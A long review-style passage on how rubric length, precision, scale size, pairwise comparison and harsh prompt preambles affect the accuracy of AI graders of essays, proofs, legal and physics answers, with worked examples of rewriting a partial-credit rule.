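Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, tested whether shortening a rubric makes AI scoring worse. Four models scored all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, or with only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, the summarized rubric worked practically as well as the full one, and both beat the bare instruction. Where the full rubric was significantly better, its lead in QWK was below 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with each increase in detail because it gave higher and higher marks. Even the better results reached a QWK of only around 0.6, whereas experts usually agree with each other at 0.8 to 0.9. Harada and colleagues similarly found that a rubric that started as one sentence matched the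 official one after refinement.

Some of the benefit of using a rubric may come from calibration alone. To match the three levels of TOEFL11, Yoshida counted model scores above 3 as high, 3 as medium and below 3 as low. Without a rubric, the model has no definition of a 3. If it scores slightly too high, many medium essays count as high and QWK drops, even if the model ranks the essays just as well as it would with a rubric.

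*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced the detailed rubric for an ASAP essay task with a generic one, and QWK for the overall score fell from 0.638 to 0.561. The apparent contradiction with Yoshida may arise because a summary and a generic rubric remove different things. Yoshida's 78-word summary still describes every score and mentions the topic, organization, examples and language, though not all four at each level, while a generic rubric drops whatever was specific to the task. A model can apparently do without the extra words as long as the main criteria remain.

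In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested which information matters by having six AI graders score answers to 12 open questions from Taiwanese national exams under three conditions. With the full rubric, agreement between the graders, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.880. It was 0.888 when Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer. When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

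The loss depended on the question. The graders still told good answers from bad ones in mathematics and on one civics question, where they could work out the right answer themselves. On questions that could be checked only against the official answer, the gap between the scores of the best and worst answers shrank to about a third of its size. Three of the 12 questions were essays, whose scores barely changed under any condition. They had no official answer, so they add nothing to the comparison.

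Language models wrote all the answers in Lin's test and no human marker scored them, so the ICC shows only that AI graders agreed with each other. They could share a mistake about partial credit that a human marker would have caught by using the criteria. Still, the result is a useful warning against spending days on score descriptions while leaving out the model answer.

### Extra checklist items that don't help

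Adding items to check is another way to make a rubric more detailed. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write yes/no checklists for judging chatbots' responses. Eight models then either chose the better of two responses or scored one from 1 to 5, using a checklist only where their scores without one were inconsistent. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models compared pairs, and in none when they gave scores.

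Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had made a small model's scores worse. In the scoring task, removing an item brought the score closer to the human one for 599 of 1,472 items, or 41%. But when they read a sample of harmful items, they found over 85% usable, and most of these overlapped with criteria that people had written. They suggest that the human scores were inconsistent. This is likely, since the raters' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

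Chance could also explain the 41%. Removing any item shifts the score a little, and if the shifts were random, up to half of the items would look harmful. The figure therefore shows that a sensible item can fail to bring an AI grader closer to people, but not that two in five items are bad.

The way rubric items are presented to a model also affects its grading. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o answer yes/no questions about whether responses followed instructions, and measured rank agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match. Tau was 0.46 when each question had its own model call and 0.17 when all the questions shared one call, in which GPT-4o answered yes too often. Worked examples and background helped GPT-4o grade essays, raising agreement on word choice from 0.45 to 0.55, but they lowered Llama 3.1's agreement from 0.55 to 0.51.

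An AI grader that gives separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion may not have judged them separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the internal activity of 25 small models as they scored English essays from a Taiwanese test. For each criterion, they compared good essays with copies made worse on that criterion alone, and found the direction in which the activity changed. They then pushed the activity along one of these directions and measured the effect on the score. Pushing along the grammar direction helped an essay with damaged grammar only about 2% more than pushing along another criterion's direction did. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models that schools use may separate the criteria better.

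More precise wording can improve consistency without improving accuracy. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses on which five recent AI graders disagreed most and had a model clarify them. On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works like kappa for several graders. Clarifying the same number of randomly chosen clauses produced almost none of this gain. The graders' agreement with human experts on the summaries didn't rise. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

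That is roughly what one would expect, because the model that clarified the clauses never saw a human score. It could settle what a clause meant, but it couldn't know whether the experts had read it the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar rise in consistency. Two models rating how serious the omissions in clinical notes were had a kappa of 0.18 without a rubric, and two other models had 0.66 with one. Neither figure measures whether the ratings matched doctors' views.

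### RAND's comparison of five ways to use a rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, is the broadest test of added structure. It used four expert-graded collections: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about laboratory biology, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software.

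The first and simplest method gave the model the experts' rubric unchanged, in a single call. In the second, a model first rewrote the rubric with more rules, examples and instructions. The third checked each required item in its own call and added up the results. The fourth used a model to turn the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria, and the fifth used a program to search for a better prompt. The last two tuned the weights or the prompt on artificial answers. One model wrote these answers and another scored them.

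The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale, averaged over five OpenAI and Anthropic models. RAND used item-by-item checks and weighted criteria on different collections.

| Collection | Unchanged rubric | Rewritten rubric | Item by item | Weighted criteria | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| Harmful requests | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
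| Biology answers | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| DNA ordering | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

The unchanged rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four collections. Checking items separately did best on the biology answers, which had up to 22 items each, but only because it helped the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. A small model may be less able than a larger one to check a long list of items all at once.

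RAND's headline result, that the unchanged rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, measures the benefit of a better model, because it compares the five models with weaker graders that used the same rubric. The evidence about rubrics comes from comparing each model's errors under different rubrics, and some of those differences are tiny. On the essays, GPT-4.1 had an error of 13.4% with the unchanged rubric and 13.1% with the rewritten one.

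Some of the larger failures seem to have happened because the models gave nearly every answer the same score, which suggests a fault in the scale or the instructions rather than too much detail. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% on the harmful requests. With the searched prompt, four of the five had an error of exactly 18.8% on DNA ordering. Different models rarely do equally badly for any other reason.

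The comparison is a good reason to test a rubric that a model has elaborated before using it. It is much weaker evidence about rubrics that people rewrite by hand or refine against real graded answers, because RAND tried neither. All five models are now old, and RAND didn't include a condition without a rubric.

### Why agreement falls on a finer scale

A more detailed rubric often has more score levels, which makes agreement harder. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. They conclude that the model is good at binary grading but struggles with finer partial credit.

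The scale alone could cause a drop of this size. Suppose that the markers and the AI grader each form an impression of an answer's quality, that both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution, and that they correlate at $\rho$. If both graders split their impressions into a better and a worse half, they agree on a share of the answers equal to

$$p_o = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

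With $\rho = 0.72$, this is 76%, and kappa is 0.51, as in the study. If both graders instead split the same impressions into five equal groups, they agree on only about 41% of the answers, and kappa falls to about 0.27. Agreement drops because there are more boundaries that can separate the two graders' impressions of an answer, not because either grader judges worse. QWK, which gives partial credit for near misses, would rise from 0.51 to about 0.67.

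Deng and colleagues' kappa of 0.34 is above this 0.27, so their result could occur even if models aren't especially weak at judging partial credit. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the five labels (correct, contradictory, partially correct or incomplete, irrelevant, and outside the subject) aren't an ordered scale. The prompt lists the labels without defining them, so a model has to guess where "irrelevant" ends and "outside the subject" begins. A test of how the number of levels affects grading should use an ordered scale, define every level, and report what happens when the five-level scores are merged into two.

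In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the people and the models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale. Everyone could use fractions, so the study changed the range of numbers more than the number of possible scores. The results give a mild reason to prefer 0 to 5, but no reason to think that each extra level reduces agreement.

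### Comparing two scripts instead of scoring one

Another option is to drop the scale and the rubric. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a measure of quality. In a common version, each script $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats script $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

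The program finds the values of $\theta$ that best fit the choices. A class of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, so judges normally see only some of them. The result is a ranking that also shows how far apart the scripts are. Turning it into marks requires some scripts whose marks people have already agreed.

The British company No More Marking runs such assessments for schools and has used AI judges in them since 2025. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people agree on the better piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the figures after removing chance are about 0.70 and 0.65. Christodoulou and Wheadon also split schools between human and AI judges, and pupils' results correlated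 from one session to the next about equally well in both groups. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with handwriting.

The company sells this kind of assessment, so outsiders should check these claims before relying on them. The percentages also depend on which scripts are paired, since both people and models will look good if many pairs put a strong script against a weak one. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves point out that judges could agree perfectly while measuring something as trivial as length.

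Some independent support comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted an AI model to produce legal work at three levels of quality on 30 tasks. Practising lawyers either scored the work with detailed rubrics or compared it in pairs. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern.

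That gap exaggerates the difference between single judgments, because the correlation pools many of them to rank three levels. For single judgments, comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores matched it 54% of the time. The intended order is also only the order the prompts asked for. If the better versions improved on style or persuasiveness, a rubric that mostly lists legal points would miss the improvement, though it may be intended to ignore those qualities.

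Comparison seems most useful for qualities that checklists handle badly, such as persuasiveness. It's a poor fit for the vinegar question, where a student needs to know which missing detail lost them a point. The two methods can also be combined. *LCES* (2025) describes a system that gives the model a rubric along with each pair of essays. It asks about every pair twice, because models tend to favour an essay for its position in the prompt.

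### Which tasks favour detail, and how to test why

Detail helps most when it gives the model information it can't work out from the question, such as the official answer to a geography question or a ruling that labels on containers earn no marks. A mathematics problem that the model can solve needs less detail. Long lists of required facts are better checked one fact at a time, especially with a small model. For essays, a short description of each level may work as well as a long one, as long as it keeps what is specific to the task. When the score depends on how strongly a quality is present, such as a critical stance, a longer list of required elements can make grading worse.

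These patterns come from studies that changed several things at once. For instance, Tang and colleagues' physics checklist differed from the earlier rubric in both precision and format. A cleaner experiment would compare eight rubrics for the same question, covering every combination of short or long, vague or precise, and level descriptions or checklist.

For the vinegar question, the vague versions could reward "relevant missing information", while the precise ones would list the details that count and specify that labels don't. The long versions would add text with no bearing on the score, such as a restatement of the procedure and general advice on fair marking, so that they are longer without being more informative. Human markers would have to decide what counts, because rulings invented by a model may only make AI graders agree with each other. All eight versions should use the same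 0-to-3 scale and output format, and nobody should change them after seeing the test answers.

The experiment would also need a condition with no rubric and one with only a reference answer. Han and Kim's control is worth copying too. They clarified some randomly chosen clauses as well as the disputed ones, to check that any gain came from settling the disputes and not from the editing itself.

About 600 answers would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two versions, assuming that on a fifth of the answers, one version matches the markers and the other doesn't. Each ASAP-SAS question has at least twice that many answers. The test should include both question 4 and the vinegar question, and both a small model and a strong one, because Yoshida, RAND, and Huynh and colleagues all found that the same change can help one model and hurt another. If precise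 wording helps equally in both formats, teachers can keep their level descriptions and just settle the borderline cases. The case for rewriting the whole rubric is much stronger if precise wording helps only in a checklist.

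## What goes wrong when a rubric is vague about partial credit

Full marks and zero are fairly easy to describe, because one answer has everything the question asks for and the other has nothing that counts, but the scores in between are harder. Phrases such as "partially correct" and "some understanding" cover a range of answers without defining the minimum for that range or when an answer deserves more. Human markers settle those limits when they practise together, whereas an AI grader has to guess them.

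The middle of the scale would be the hardest part to grade even with a perfect rubric, because a middling answer can be scored too high or too low, while the best and worst answers can be misjudged in only one direction. Suppose that a marker's and an AI grader's impressions of quality are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8, and that each grader splits the answers into three equal groups. They then agree on about 72% of the answers that the marker puts in the top or bottom group, but on only about 50% of those in the middle. The instructors in the physics study also disagreed slightly more on mid-level answers than on the rest. Vague wording adds to this disagreement, and it's the part of the problem that a teacher can fix.

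### Where a score begins and ends

Chu, Li and colleagues tested CARO on science questions, one of which asks elementary pupils how a peregrine falcon sees a pigeon. A full explanation has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, it reflects off the pigeon, it enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. Markers scored the answers from 0 to 4. An answer with one or two steps earns 2 and one with no accurate step earns 1, which presumably leaves 0 for blank or irrelevant answers.

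With the original rubric, GPT-4o-mini gave far too many 1s. It gave a 1 to 24 answers that deserved a 2 and to 8 that deserved a 3, and it got none of the 2s, 3s or 4s right. One pupil wrote that the sun is the light source and that the light travels to the eye. The model penalised this answer for the steps it left out and gave no credit for the step it contained. Accuracy was 0.49, but about half of the answers deserved a 1, so giving every answer a 1 would have been about as accurate. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.02.

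CARO, which repairs one type of error at a time, started with the 24 under-marked answers. It traced them to a lack of guidance on recognising partial understanding. The numbering may also have misled the model, since anyone who expects one point per step would give a one-step answer a 1. The new rule gave a 2 to any answer with at least one correct element of the four steps, unless the answer contained "entirely irrelevant information".

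By the second round, only 4 of those 24 errors remained, the number of correct 2s had risen from 0 to 21, and kappa was 0.49. But the model also gave a 2 to 9 answers that deserved a 1 because they had no valid step. CARO added a second rule, under which a 2 requires at least one identifiable step in the light's journey and vague remarks about "seeing" get a 1. This reduced the number of over-marked answers from 9 to 5 without bringing back the under-marking, and kappa reached 0.55. Averaged over three runs, the test kappa for this question rose from 0.04 to 0.56, compared with 0.46 for GradeOpt.

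The first rule describes what is enough for a 2, and the second describes what looks similar but isn't enough. A teacher who writes only the first should expect some over-marking.

Neither rule sets an upper limit for a 2, so an answer with three correct steps also satisfies "at least one". This may be why the model did not correctly give a 3 until the fourth round. The rubrics in *Alice* (2026), a German collection of graded short answers, are nested in the same way, so a student who meets a higher level also meets the weaker conditions of the lower ones. A rubric with nested levels therefore needs either an instruction to give the highest level reached or limits such as "one or two steps, but not three".

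### What earns the credit

The pupils lost credit they had earned, whereas the mathematics teachers who got a 1 just for writing that a student had "some understanding" hadn't earned it. On their rubric, a 1 means that the teacher shows partial understanding, so the model may have matched the phrase to the score's description without distinguishing the student's understanding from the teacher's.

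Stronger praise had a larger effect. According to CARO, when the teachers' answers got 2 but deserved 0, the cause was general compliments such as "good number sense".

Problems also arise when a rubric doesn't make clear what kind of thing earns credit. In *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl distinguishes rubrics that reward correct results, issues noticed, or arguments made. A student who guesses the right verdict gets credit under a rubric that rewards results but not under one that rewards arguments. Nagl recommends crediting arguments, partly because good reasoning can lead to a different but defensible verdict.

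In mathematics, a step can look complete and still deserve no credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof about sharing out cupcakes that applies Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in a group can be matched with a different item. The writer had set up the matching wrongly, so the theorem didn't apply, but the AI grader still added up credit for the individual steps. Repeated runs gave similar scores, so a majority vote would have kept the mistake. When the researchers had a model argue for each possible grade, the case for 0 held up, while the case for 6 assumed the writer had corrected the setup, which the proof didn't show.

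Any checklist that lists steps but not what they depend on carries this risk. A rubric could avoid it here by giving credit for Hall's theorem only if the student applies it to a valid matching.

### What half a proof is worth

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues studied partial credit for proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). They collected 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solution. In one scheme, four checkpoints are worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, so a proof that stops after the second can't score above 3. Merely stating a theorem or trying some examples earns nothing.

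The table shows how closely o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched the experts when given different information in its prompt. A positive bias means over-marking.

| Information given to o3 | Mean absolute error | Average bias | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Official solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Solution and scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |
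| Solution and a new scheme by Gemini | 1.16 | +0.22 | 70.0% |
| Solution and a new scheme by o3 | 1.20 | +0.02 | 70.4% |

When o3 had only the problem, it scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too high. It gave one proof full marks without the solution and scheme but only 1 point with them, because it then noticed that a central inequality sometimes fails. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores changed most with the extra information and found that 80% combined polished writing with a basic logical error. Strong proofs scored 0.8 points higher with the solution and scheme than without them. So without guidance, o3 pulled scores towards the middle, as the essay graders did.

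The marking scheme helped all six models in the main comparison more than the official solution did. Lin found the opposite with Taiwanese exam answers, where AI graders needed the official answer but not the criteria. This is likely because a grader can use the official answer to tell whether a short answer is right, but can't tell from a finished proof how much credit an unfinished one deserves.

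The last two rows test what happens when the AI grader uses a different scheme from the experts. Gemini wrote the first replacement from the same instructions as the original, so the two should be about equally good, but the error still rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Adding the original scheme to the official solution had reduced the error by 0.37 points, while adding a replacement reduced it by only 0.17 or 0.13, so more than half of the benefit came from using the same scheme as the experts. Two sensible people can split 7 points differently, and an AI grader that follows one split will seem inaccurate to someone who uses the other.

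Even the best grader in the study, which took the median of five o3 runs, under-marked 12.2% of the proofs by more than a point and over-marked 10.8%. Some of the under-marking came from trivial omissions. In one geometry proof, the writer mislabelled a point, and the grader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproved.

Similar problems occurred in a university course on proofs. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that the AI grader marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip. The grader often found the same mistakes as the teaching assistants but assigned a lower category, probably because the rubric relied on the words "major" and "minor". These words are no clearer than "partially correct" unless the rubric gives examples of each.

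The proof results may not fully apply to students, whose unfinished work often looks less polished than a language model's. The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgment before they scored, which may have brought their scores closer to the AI graders'.

### One mistake, counted twice or not at all

Many answers have parts that build on each other, so one early mistake can affect everything after it. If a rubric doesn't specify how much credit the later parts should get in that case, an AI grader can give them too much or too little.

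Ma and colleagues found that a proof could lose points twice for one flaw. The flaw kept the proof from earning several checkpoints and also triggered a general deduction for a major error, so a proof with substantial progress could score 0 out of 7. Their instructions for writing grading schemes limit this by allowing only the largest deduction, but that deduction can still penalize a flaw that already kept the proof from earning checkpoints.

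In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the AI grader was too generous instead. A student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ rather than $\sin 2x$, and then worked with the wrong function. Google's Gemini identified the mistake but still gave 11 points out of 14, because it applied "error carried forward", a convention that gives credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong result. The expert gave 2, because the student's proof of where the function rises and falls was about the wrong function. By coincidence, the two functions had the same minimum on the interval, so part of the student's result looked right.

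*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a similar disagreement over a physics answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a wrong substitution as a minor numerical error and gave the answer 4 out of 5. The human marker gave it 1 because the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration derived from it.

The AI grader may not have been wrong in either case. Many teachers do carry errors forward, and a student who handles a wrong function competently has shown some understanding. The rubrics needed to distinguish a slip that leaves the task intact from a mistake that changes the task. Without that distinction, a disagreement about when to carry errors forward looks like poor grading.

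Question parts that depend on earlier parts seem to be a wider problem. In the course on proofs, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same category for 93% of the answers to one late part of a problem, but the AI grader agreed with either group on only 33%. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also found somewhat larger grading errors on longer questions with more marks in Durham University physics exams, although the number of marks explained only about a fifth of the variation.

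Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not penalise a student again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision the student made. The examiner still decides how heavily to penalise the original mistake, and a new mistake in a later part counts separately. Nagl found no study that tests whether AI graders of legal answers can follow such a rule.

### Methods that nobody foresaw

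Partial credit is especially hard to give when a student uses a valid method that the rubric doesn't mention. The AI grader in the course on proofs sometimes compared the student's work directly with the instructor's solution and chose a lower category if the approach was very different. *RealMath-Eval* reports the opposite error in one case, where a model treated a fragment as a completed alternative method and gave it nearly full credit for that part of the problem.

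Partial credit is difficult partly because people and models usually define it by splitting one solution into steps. An expert who reviewed the schemes for Ma and colleagues gave the example of a competition problem about proving a bound. The model's scheme gave points for steps of the official solution, while the competition's scheme gave points for the strength of the bound the student proved. Any method can produce a weaker bound, so the competition's scheme works for methods that nobody anticipated.

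Where that isn't possible, the prompt can tell the AI grader to match each step of an unusual method to the checkpoint that does the same job. Ma and colleagues compared flexible instructions, which included this, with instructions to follow the scheme literally. The flexible version reduced o3's average error from 1.10 to 0.96. Two other models did better with the literal version, including Gemini, whose error fell from 1.34 to 1.23, so only some models could be trusted to recognise equivalent steps.

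A different method can also change how many steps an answer needs. Nagl imagines a legal question with part A worth 4 points and part B worth 6, where B arises only if the student answers yes to A. A student with a good argument for no never reaches B. Scoring this answer out of 10 penalises a legitimate solution, but scoring it out of 4 gives full marks for a short piece of work. An AI grader can't resolve this by reading more carefully, so the examiner has to decide in advance what the shorter answer is worth.

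### When the experts themselves disagree

A rubric can also be vague because the markers themselves don't know what they want, as a study of the Thai bar exam shows. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 AI graders score the same 15 essay answers. Each had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer.

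Under the regulation, graders first separate correct conclusions from incorrect ones and then grade the reasoning. If the conclusion is correct, unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 points out of 10, somewhat acceptable reasoning 2 to 5, acceptable reasoning 5 to 6, good reasoning 7 to 8, and very good reasoning 9 to 10. A score of 5 can therefore mean either somewhat acceptable or acceptable reasoning. The regulation also doesn't explain how to tell the categories apart.

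One candidate answered a question about the authority of company directors and correctly concluded that a seller could demand payment. The candidate discussed good faith, which decides the case, but never cited section 1023/1, which contains the rule. The three examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8. They all agreed that the conclusion was correct, but one thought the missing section number made the reasoning unusable, while the other two still considered it good. The grading regulation supports both readings because it has no rule for this omission.

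Three leading AI graders gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. They also noticed the missing section but called the reasoning acceptable, a category none of the examiners had chosen. The examiners disagreed about the same omission in two more answers to this question. The strict examiner gave those answers 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 7.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 AI graders as in or near the majority's range on these three answers, but they use a generous cutoff, an average of 5. Only 16 averaged between 6 and 8, where the two lenient examiners scored. None consistently matched the strict examiner. The closest, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave 1, 0.5 and 5.5.

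One AI grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have had trouble with the width of the categories. It gave the 15 answers only two different scores, 3.5 and 7.5. These are the midpoints of the ranges 2 to 5 and 7 to 8, so it apparently chose a category and then took the middle. The regulation doesn't describe how a 2 differs from a 5, so it gives a grader no reason to choose any other score within the range.

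Agreement figures would hide most of this. On the other two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among the three leading AI graders. On the question with the missing section, alpha was 0.68 for the AI graders and −0.34 for the examiners. The AI graders look much more reliable here, but they had only settled on one answer to a grading question that the examiners hadn't resolved.

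A refinement cycle would hide it too. If the graded sample came from the strict examiner, the AI grader would learn to give at most 1 when the section number is missing. If the sample came from either of the other examiners, it would learn to give 7 or 8. Each refined rubric could agree very well with its own examiner, and the results wouldn't show that a colleague would have failed the same candidate. Averaging the examiners' scores doesn't help, because the AI graders would look almost perfect when compared with an average of 5.3 for the first answer, even though none of the examiners thought that score was right.

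The study is small, and the three disputed answers all involve the same omission. The researchers also deliberately didn't have the examiners practise together beforehand, which probably widened the split. A practice session might have resolved the disagreement in five minutes. But someone has to notice the disagreement first, so at least two people should score some of the same answers before anyone uses those answers to refine a rubric.

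### Rewriting one partial-credit rule

A school could avoid these problems by abolishing partial credit, but the proof study suggests that its AI graders would then be worse at telling good work from bad. Ma and colleagues had AI graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A grader that only sorted proofs into correct and incorrect picked ones worth 2.48 points on average, while one that scored from 0 to 7 picked ones worth 4.14. The best possible choices averaged 4.62. Sharma and colleagues, whose AI graders agreed better with people on yes/no verdicts, conclude instead that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad. Banning partial credit in the prompt also risks stopping the grading altogether, as the instruction "never give partial credit" did for two of the three models Habibullah and colleagues tested.

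It's usually better to define the middle scores than to remove them. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (Šindelář, Prášil et al., 2026) does this for questions modelled on PISA, an international test of teenagers. A language model writes each rubric in three parts, for full, partial and no credit, and a second model rejects the rubric if the parts overlap. But the paper's own definitions of partial and no credit overlap. Partial credit requires "at least partially correct reasoning", and an answer with "little to no correct reasoning" gets none, so an answer with a little correct reasoning could fit either. Banning overlap works only if the parts describe things a grader can check.

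Take the physics problem about the stone thrown from a library roof. Suppose that finding the stone's velocity when it lands is worth 2 points, and that the rubric gives 1 point to an answer that is "partially correct or shows some understanding". A rewritten version can start with two requirements:

- **Components:** the student calculates the horizontal and vertical parts of the velocity at landing, with gravity changing only the vertical part.
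- **Combination:** the student combines the two parts into a speed and a direction.

An answer that meets both earns 2 points, an answer that meets exactly one earns 1, and an answer that meets neither earns 0. These descriptions can't overlap, because every answer meets none, one or two of the requirements. The rubric then needs a ruling for each kind of answer that could cause a dispute:

- Naming a method, such as "split the velocity into components", earns nothing unless the student carries it out.
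- Missing units don't cost anything in this part.
- If the student uses a wrong landing time from an earlier part, judge the work on that time and take nothing off again. A new mistake fails only the requirement in which it occurs.
- If the student ignores gravity, the answer earns 0, because it no longer addresses the problem.
- A student may find the speed from conservation of energy. The speed then earns 1 point and the direction earns the other. Use one route only, and don't add points from both.
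- If the student uses a valid method that fits neither route, or gives two contradictory answers, send the work to the teacher without a score.

Nagl's review supports much of this, including the yes/no requirements, the separate route for another method and the referral to a person. Nagl also recommends deciding in advance which mistakes are serious enough to override the other points, as the ruling on gravity does. In a Polish study that the review describes, an AI grader had the exam committee's criteria and solution but still gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three legal judgments that the committee had failed for fundamental errors.

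These invented answers show what the new rule does:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct work throughout, but with a wrong landing time from an earlier part | 2 |
| Both components correct, then stops | 1 |
| Correct speed from conservation of energy, no direction | 1 |
| Explains that gravity affects the vertical motion, calculates nothing | 0 |
| Ignores gravity, then combines the components correctly | 0 |

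Under the old wording, a grader could have defended a 1 for every answer in the table. A teacher may still disagree with some of the new scores. The marker who gave the other physics answer 1 out of 5 might not want to give full marks after a wrong landing time, and a teacher who cares about units could make them a third requirement. With the new wording, both can see which line to change.

Invented answers like these can also test an AI grader before it grades students' work. Nagl suggests starting with a real answer, changing one thing at a time, and deciding beforehand how much the score may change. To test the ruling on earlier mistakes, a teacher could change the landing time in a correct solution and recalculate everything after it. The score for the velocity should stay at 2. If the teacher then adds a new mistake to the vertical component and carries it through, the score should fall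 to 1.

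## How instructions to be strict or lenient change partial credit

A rubric that defines partial credit precisely can still produce strange scores if another part of the grading prompt conflicts with it. Many prompts open with a general instruction about severity, such as an order to grade strictly. The rubric might give half marks for half a solution, while the opening instruction says to withhold marks from incomplete work. A human marker would probably treat the instruction as advice for close calls, but some models respond by giving nearly every student zero.

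### One harsh preamble, two computing exams

Habibullah and colleagues found this in two practical exams at a Saudi university. In the computer vision exam, 570 students wrote code for three questions worth 35 points in total. The machine learning exam had 1,038 students and was worth 65 points. Two markers independently graded every student, and the researchers tried 171 combinations of model and prompt on the first exam and 162 on the second.

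With an ordinary prompt, the best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, did very well on the computer vision exam. It was 1.64 points from the markers' average, while the markers differed from each other by 2.61. Comparison with each marker separately is a harder test, but the grader was still closer to each marker, at 2.23 and 1.92 points, than they were to each other. OpRaise's much weaker results on psychology essays suggest that this success depends on the kind of work.

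The ordinary prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh preamble replaced this with three sentences. The first described the model as a harsh teaching assistant. The second told it to give the "minimum defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from what the rubric required. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The rest of the prompt, including the points available for each part of a task, stayed the same.

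The researchers tried the harsh preamble on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the computer vision exam, 14 of them had an average error of at least 8 points, about three times the disagreement between the markers. The markers gave students an average of 26 points, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average of 0.00, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. A GLM model with 106 billion parameters was off by 21 points, while a Qwen model with 7 billion was off by 7.9.

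### The damage came from two sentences

Habibullah and colleagues gave three of the models different parts of the preamble to find out which words mattered. The table shows the average error in points on the computer vision exam. An error of 26 means nearly everyone got 0.

| Preamble | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("strict but fair") | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
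| "Harsh" sentence only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| "Harsh" and minimum score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| "Harsh" and no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

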